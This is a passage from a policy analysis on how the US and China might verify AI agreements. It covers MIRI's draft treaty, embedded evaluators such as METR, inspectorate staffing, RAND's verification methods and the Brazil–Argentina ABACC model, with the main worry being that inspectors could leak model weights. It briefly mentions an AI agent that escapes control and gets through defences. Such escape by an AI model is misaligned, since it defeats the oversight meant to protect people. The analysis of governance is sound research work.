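Even this channel raises a small version of the inspection problem, because a useful warning about an AI agent that has escaped control might reveal which defences it got through. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents.

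The dialogue's first round was due in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (bdnews24, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He described no way for either government to check whether the other was complying.

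A wider agreement looks further off. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry repeated that it wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The UN held the first full session of its dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July and will hold the next in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?*. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, therefore opposes the kind of global regulation that an international inspectorate would probably enforce.

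Suspicion of spying also made it a bad time to ask Congress to admit Chinese inspectors. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the head of the chip designer Nvidia resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets.

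### Outsiders whom the companies invite

Developers have moved faster than governments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had assessed Anthropic's pace of research.

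METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. Other evaluators are more restricted. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

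Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The daily access may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their regulators. METR's task is also to assess models, safety practices and risk management, not to test whether a thief could copy the model weights. If Anthropic will not show its model architecture to a nonprofit from its own country, it is unlikely to want to show it to a Chinese official.

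OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which quotes CNBC interviews. That month, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If they are, foreign inspectors who depended on interviews would probably learn even less, because employees who spoke too freely to them might face espionage charges as well as dismissal.

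Foreign public bodies have occasionally tested models. According to the think tank CEPA, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of its Claude Mythos model, and it published an evaluation within a week. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that Anthropic opened a programme for a model with advanced cybersecurity skills to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June 2026, but Europe then lost access. Even with access, a foreign agency can test what a model does without seeing how the developer secures it.

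### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make inspection mandatory rather than voluntary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards AI that could outthink and destroy humanity. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and that verification would risk leaking sensitive information.

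The draft makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each can veto what a Coalition Technical Body does. The Council appoints and can recall the technical body's head, and Council members fund its budget. The technical body would therefore be an international secretariat answering to two countries, whereas the IAEA answers to a board of 35.

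Article IV of the draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Before such a run, the developer must report all its training code and data to the technical body, whose staff examine them under supervision. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be on site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can withhold approval or demand changes. An American developer would thus need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa. This gives inspectors from a rival state a power that New START inspectors never had. A government could use it to delay a competitor, or refuse to sign until the developer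 explained more.

Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away from the site. But they must check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, so they need to understand the code well enough to recognise a new method. A new method might be the most valuable thing at the site to a rival developer, and an expert could remember the idea behind it without taking notes.

Another clause weakens the ban on removing data much more. It requires the developer to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the final trained version, and those copies would contain the model weights. The models would be smaller than the leading ones of 2025, and the draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. Still, an agreement meant to protect weights would need to keep those copies at the developer's site.

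Article VII would put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under continuous monitoring, possibly with inspectors, cameras and power measurements. The technical body could set different rules for sites that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues have military and intelligence data centres in mind, and admit that other parties may find the exemption unfair. Frontier developers could reasonably claim the same treatment, and if they all got it, human inspectors would have the least access to the sites where a theft would do the most harm.

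Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on banned research, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They could track those people's jobs and place embedded auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. This would give an intelligence service something close to a list of recruitment targets. Some of the researchers might also need money, because the treaty would have ended their work.

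Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith to the technical body or to another government, cancels nondisclosure agreements that would prevent such reports, and calls for states to offer these people asylum. Their reports could expose a secret project that no inspector would find. But the article would also give employees an official reason to talk to another government, which would make it hard for a counterintelligence officer to tell an honest whistleblower from an employee whom the other side was recruiting.

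Under Article X, the Council can order a challenge inspection of a suspected site if there is credible information about a secret project. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another party may search people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, who come from lists that the technical body helps to maintain. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

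This lets the inspected state veto individual inspectors, much as at the IAEA, and gives the accusing state the same power. The Council's unanimity rule is a larger obstacle, because the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft takes the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

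Article XII lets a party with credible evidence of forbidden work sabotage AI projects through cyber operations, seize chips or attack data centres as a last resort. Information from inspections would help it do so. Each party must declare where its larger clusters are and update the list every 90 days, and an inspector who learned how a site's network worked would know something useful to a saboteur. Russia made a similar complaint about New START inspections in 2023.

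### A technical body that passes everything on

Under the last part of Article X, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including inspection results. It "does not filter or withhold information" from either. Each country then adds its own intelligence and reaches its own conclusions.

MIRI's rule removes most of the protection that neutral staff could offer against a rival. Suppose a Swiss inspector joins a challenge inspection at an American developer and records an unfixed weakness in its network. If the record enters the technical body's files, China is entitled to it. The OPCW forbids its staff to tell any state what they learned about another, but under MIRI's rule the technical body would break the treaty by withholding the record from China.

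The draft does include some protection earlier in the process. Challenge inspectors must pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, and the division that collects information must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. The inspectors would have to decide at the site what to leave out, perhaps while the host argued for reporting less and the accuser for reporting more. A weakness in the developer's security would often not be pertinent, because the treaty mainly limits training and research. If an agreement also covered security, such weaknesses would be pertinent, because inspectors would be there to find them.

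Scher and colleagues support the rule because they believe that both powers would insist on reaching their own conclusions, and that neither would trust an organisation that might be hiding something. Coe and Vaynman identified the same difficulty with third parties. Unfiltered sharing solves this problem by giving up confidentiality between the two powers.

Sharing inspection files with Council members would also change who had a reason to infiltrate the technical body. China and the United States would gain little by planting an agent there to read files they already received, although an agent could still influence what went into them. Other governments would still want those files. Their developers would also be worse off, because Washington and Beijing would receive inspection results from France or Japan, while those countries would have no equal right to see American or Chinese results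 unless they joined the Council.

A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. The two powers could receive everything about chips and training runs, while findings about a developer's defences stayed at its site and only a verdict on those defences left the country. The powers would then have to trust the verdict without seeing the findings behind it, which MIRI's draft is meant to avoid.

### A new inspectorate, or national ones first

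Andersson Sundén and colleagues, one of the two Uppsala teams, want a new organisation like the OPCW rather than giving the job to the IAEA. They cite the record of past treaties and also argue that AI needs its own procedures, because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the OPCW still largely uses its 1997 rules. An AI inspector also has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present.

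Their organisation would begin by remotely monitoring power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use, and by reviewing data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would inspect others when something looked wrong or a member state asked. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically. The team points out that states rarely accuse a country that has a powerful ally, so inspections should not depend on an accusation.

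The proposal's main advantage for limiting espionage is that inspectors would visit fewer sites. But remote monitoring of this kind would reveal little about a developer's security, because a stolen password, for example, would not show up in power grid data. Inspectors would still have to check security on site, and the proposal does not specify how to staff the organisation or what access its inspectors would have.

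The other Uppsala team, Chennery and colleagues, would have governments oversee AI laboratories first and build an international inspectorate later. If each government oversees only its own laboratories, foreigners don't see the laboratories' defences, and the government can use vetted officials and its ordinary criminal law against leaks. A developer might also fix its worst security weaknesses before a foreign inspector arrived.

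National oversight gives a rival almost nothing it can rely on. China would have little reason to believe an American certificate that an American company was secure, and the United States would doubt a Chinese certificate just as much. National oversight can still prepare for stronger oversight later. If both governments used similar tests and kept similar records, later inspectors could check a sample of those records instead of starting from nothing. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be a modest start, if it happens.

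The same team found that institutional inspectors have tended to get broader access to whole areas, while rival-state inspectors have concentrated on particular items in more depth. An inspection of a developer's security would need both kinds of access, because a well-protected server may still be open to attack through a forgotten account elsewhere in the company.

### Devices in place of inspectors

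Any inspector could leak secrets, so one way to reduce the risk is to send fewer inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six ways to check large-scale computing. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

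Baker and colleagues do not include visits by inspectors among the six. They list inspections for hidden data centres only as a supplement, because a state could put a site underground or spread the work over many small ones. They think the methods that rely on people could be ready soonest. A frontier model takes hundreds of people to build (Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini model), and a government that cheats has to trust all of them to keep quiet. This makes cheating harder to hide, though the advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

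They also want interviewers to keep to a narrow set of questions that both sides agreed on, so that staff reveal less by accident. They would leave spying to national services, because an international agency with permission to spy would create new intelligence risks for every member. MIRI's draft also relies on national intelligence services and does not give its technical body a spy service.

The devices would need inspectors of their own. Measuring computing accurately might require a sensor or interception device for nearly every AI chip in a data centre, which means millions of them. Somebody would have to build them, install them and check them for tampering. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not hidden a transmitter inside, as with the satellite receivers under New START. Using fewer sensors, perhaps one for each rack of servers, would be cheaper but leave more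 room for cheating.

Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford are also hopeful about specialised hardware. Baker and colleagues have sketched plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they are more cautious about the chip-based methods, which they expect cheats to be able to get around until researchers make substantial progress.

### What the drafts leave out

Most of this work concerns how developers use their computers, not how well they guard their models. The table compares the proposals' provisions on security audits and vetting.

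| Proposal | Who would check | Audit of the developer's security | Vetting of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | American and Chinese officials, with a joint technical body | None in the articles on inspection | Approved lists for challenge teams only |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new international organisation | Not specified | Left for later work |
| Chennery and colleagues | Governments first, an international inspectorate later | Not specified | Not specified |
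| Baker and colleagues | Left open | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |

Baker and colleagues explicitly leave out the general cybersecurity of AI companies, although they note that some of their methods could help with it. For example, whistleblowers could reveal that a company had never introduced a security measure that should affect everyone's daily work, such as secure logins. They would probably not expose a subtle flaw that only two engineers knew about.

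MIRI's articles on inspection require no background checks or personal secrecy agreements. They also do not specify whether a host could refuse an embedded auditor or an inspector who approves training runs. New START required named lists of inspectors and gave grounds for removing people from them. These omissions make some sense because the draft gives the rival the results anyway, but an inspector could still recruit staff or carry secrets to a third country.

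### Pay, recruitment and the next job

An international inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects. According to the Uppsala figures, even a senior engineer at the bottom of the industry range earns $500,000 a year, at least $370,000 more than an IAEA or OPCW inspector.

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $13 million at the top of the present scale. The United States and China could easily afford the difference, but they might find it harder to persuade other members that an inspector should earn several times as much as the official who runs the organisation. An inspectorate could also save money by hiring security specialists, who probably cost less than people who can train frontier models. They need to understand networks more than model training.

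Experts from neutral countries may be harder to find than to pay. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 technical researchers work at the leading AI companies, and that only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. As part of that estimate, they counted the people credited on six models. Three American companies credited 2,164 people, about 80 per cent of the total, and three Chinese companies credited 544.

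The count slightly overstates the problem. It covers only companies that MIRI selected, and it classifies people by employer rather than nationality. An Indian or Canadian engineer at Google might make an acceptable neutral inspector, though China may not accept one who has spent ten years in California and owns shares in the company. Britain's quick evaluation of Mythos suggests that a government outside the two leading powers can recruit capable people. Still, a secretariat that excluded Americans and Chinese would have few candidates with recent experience inside a frontier developer.

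Most of those candidates would want to return to industry. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to inspect it leniently, even if nobody offers him a job during the inspection. He may also take one company's secrets to a competitor, and a limit on length of service like the OPCW's would make him leave sooner.

The companies' own evaluators face a similar conflict. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to serve as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

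An AI inspectorate could bar its former staff from working for any developer for two years and pay them during that time. If 100 inspectors each served seven years, about 14 would leave every year and about 29 would be under the ban at any time. Paying those 29 people $500,000 a year each would cost about $14 million a year, which is cheap compared with losing a frontier model. But the inspectorate could not enforce the ban alone. If a Chinese developer hired a former inspector before the two years ended, only the Chinese government could stop it, and that government might have arranged the job.

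### Brazil and Argentina's joint agency

Brazil and Argentina use a mixture of rival and joint inspection. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and each worried that the other might want a bomb. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine plants, and vice versa. A joint secretariat plans the visits and evaluates the results. The two countries take turns holding the secretariat's top post, and each appoints two of the four members of the commission above the secretariat. Most inspectors keep their jobs in their own country's nuclear organisations and work for ABACC when it sends them on a mission.

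This arrangement gives each country direct evidence from its own citizens. Because the secretariat is joint, one side's inspector cannot simply announce that the other has cheated. The arrangement also avoids much of the recruitment problem, since experts do not have to give up their careers. However, they remain close to their own governments, as seconded staff do.

The IAEA also inspects the plants that ABACC inspects and draws its own conclusions, under an agreement that Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed with it in December 1991. Other governments need this check because two neighbours that inspect only each other could agree to hide something.

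MIRI's draft already resembles ABACC in some ways, since Americans and Chinese would inspect each other's sites and a joint body would coordinate the inspections. But Brazil and Argentina had begun to trust each other before they founded ABACC. Civilian governments had replaced military ones, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants. The United States and China, by contrast, are still restricting each other's technology and accusing each other of spying.

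The secrets also differ. Argentina could not disable a Brazilian plant or take its uranium just by knowing how the building worked, but an inspector who knows how to get into a developer's network can help his government steal the model weights remotely. ABACC's arrangement would not protect against this, because it deliberately sends the neighbour's experts to the site.

Part-time inspectors would be a particular problem in AI. The Americans best able to judge a Chinese developer's security mostly work for its competitors or for American intelligence, and the same is probably true of Chinese experts and American developers. Under ABACC's system, they would return to those jobs after each visit.

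The joint secretariat would be easier to copy than the exchange of inspectors. American and Chinese officials could sit in one office, agree on a common security standard, and compare each government's reports on its own developers. They would learn less than on-site inspectors would, and each side would have to decide how far to believe the other's reports. A third party could check a few of the reports at the developers' sites, as the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina, but no such organisation exists yet for AI.
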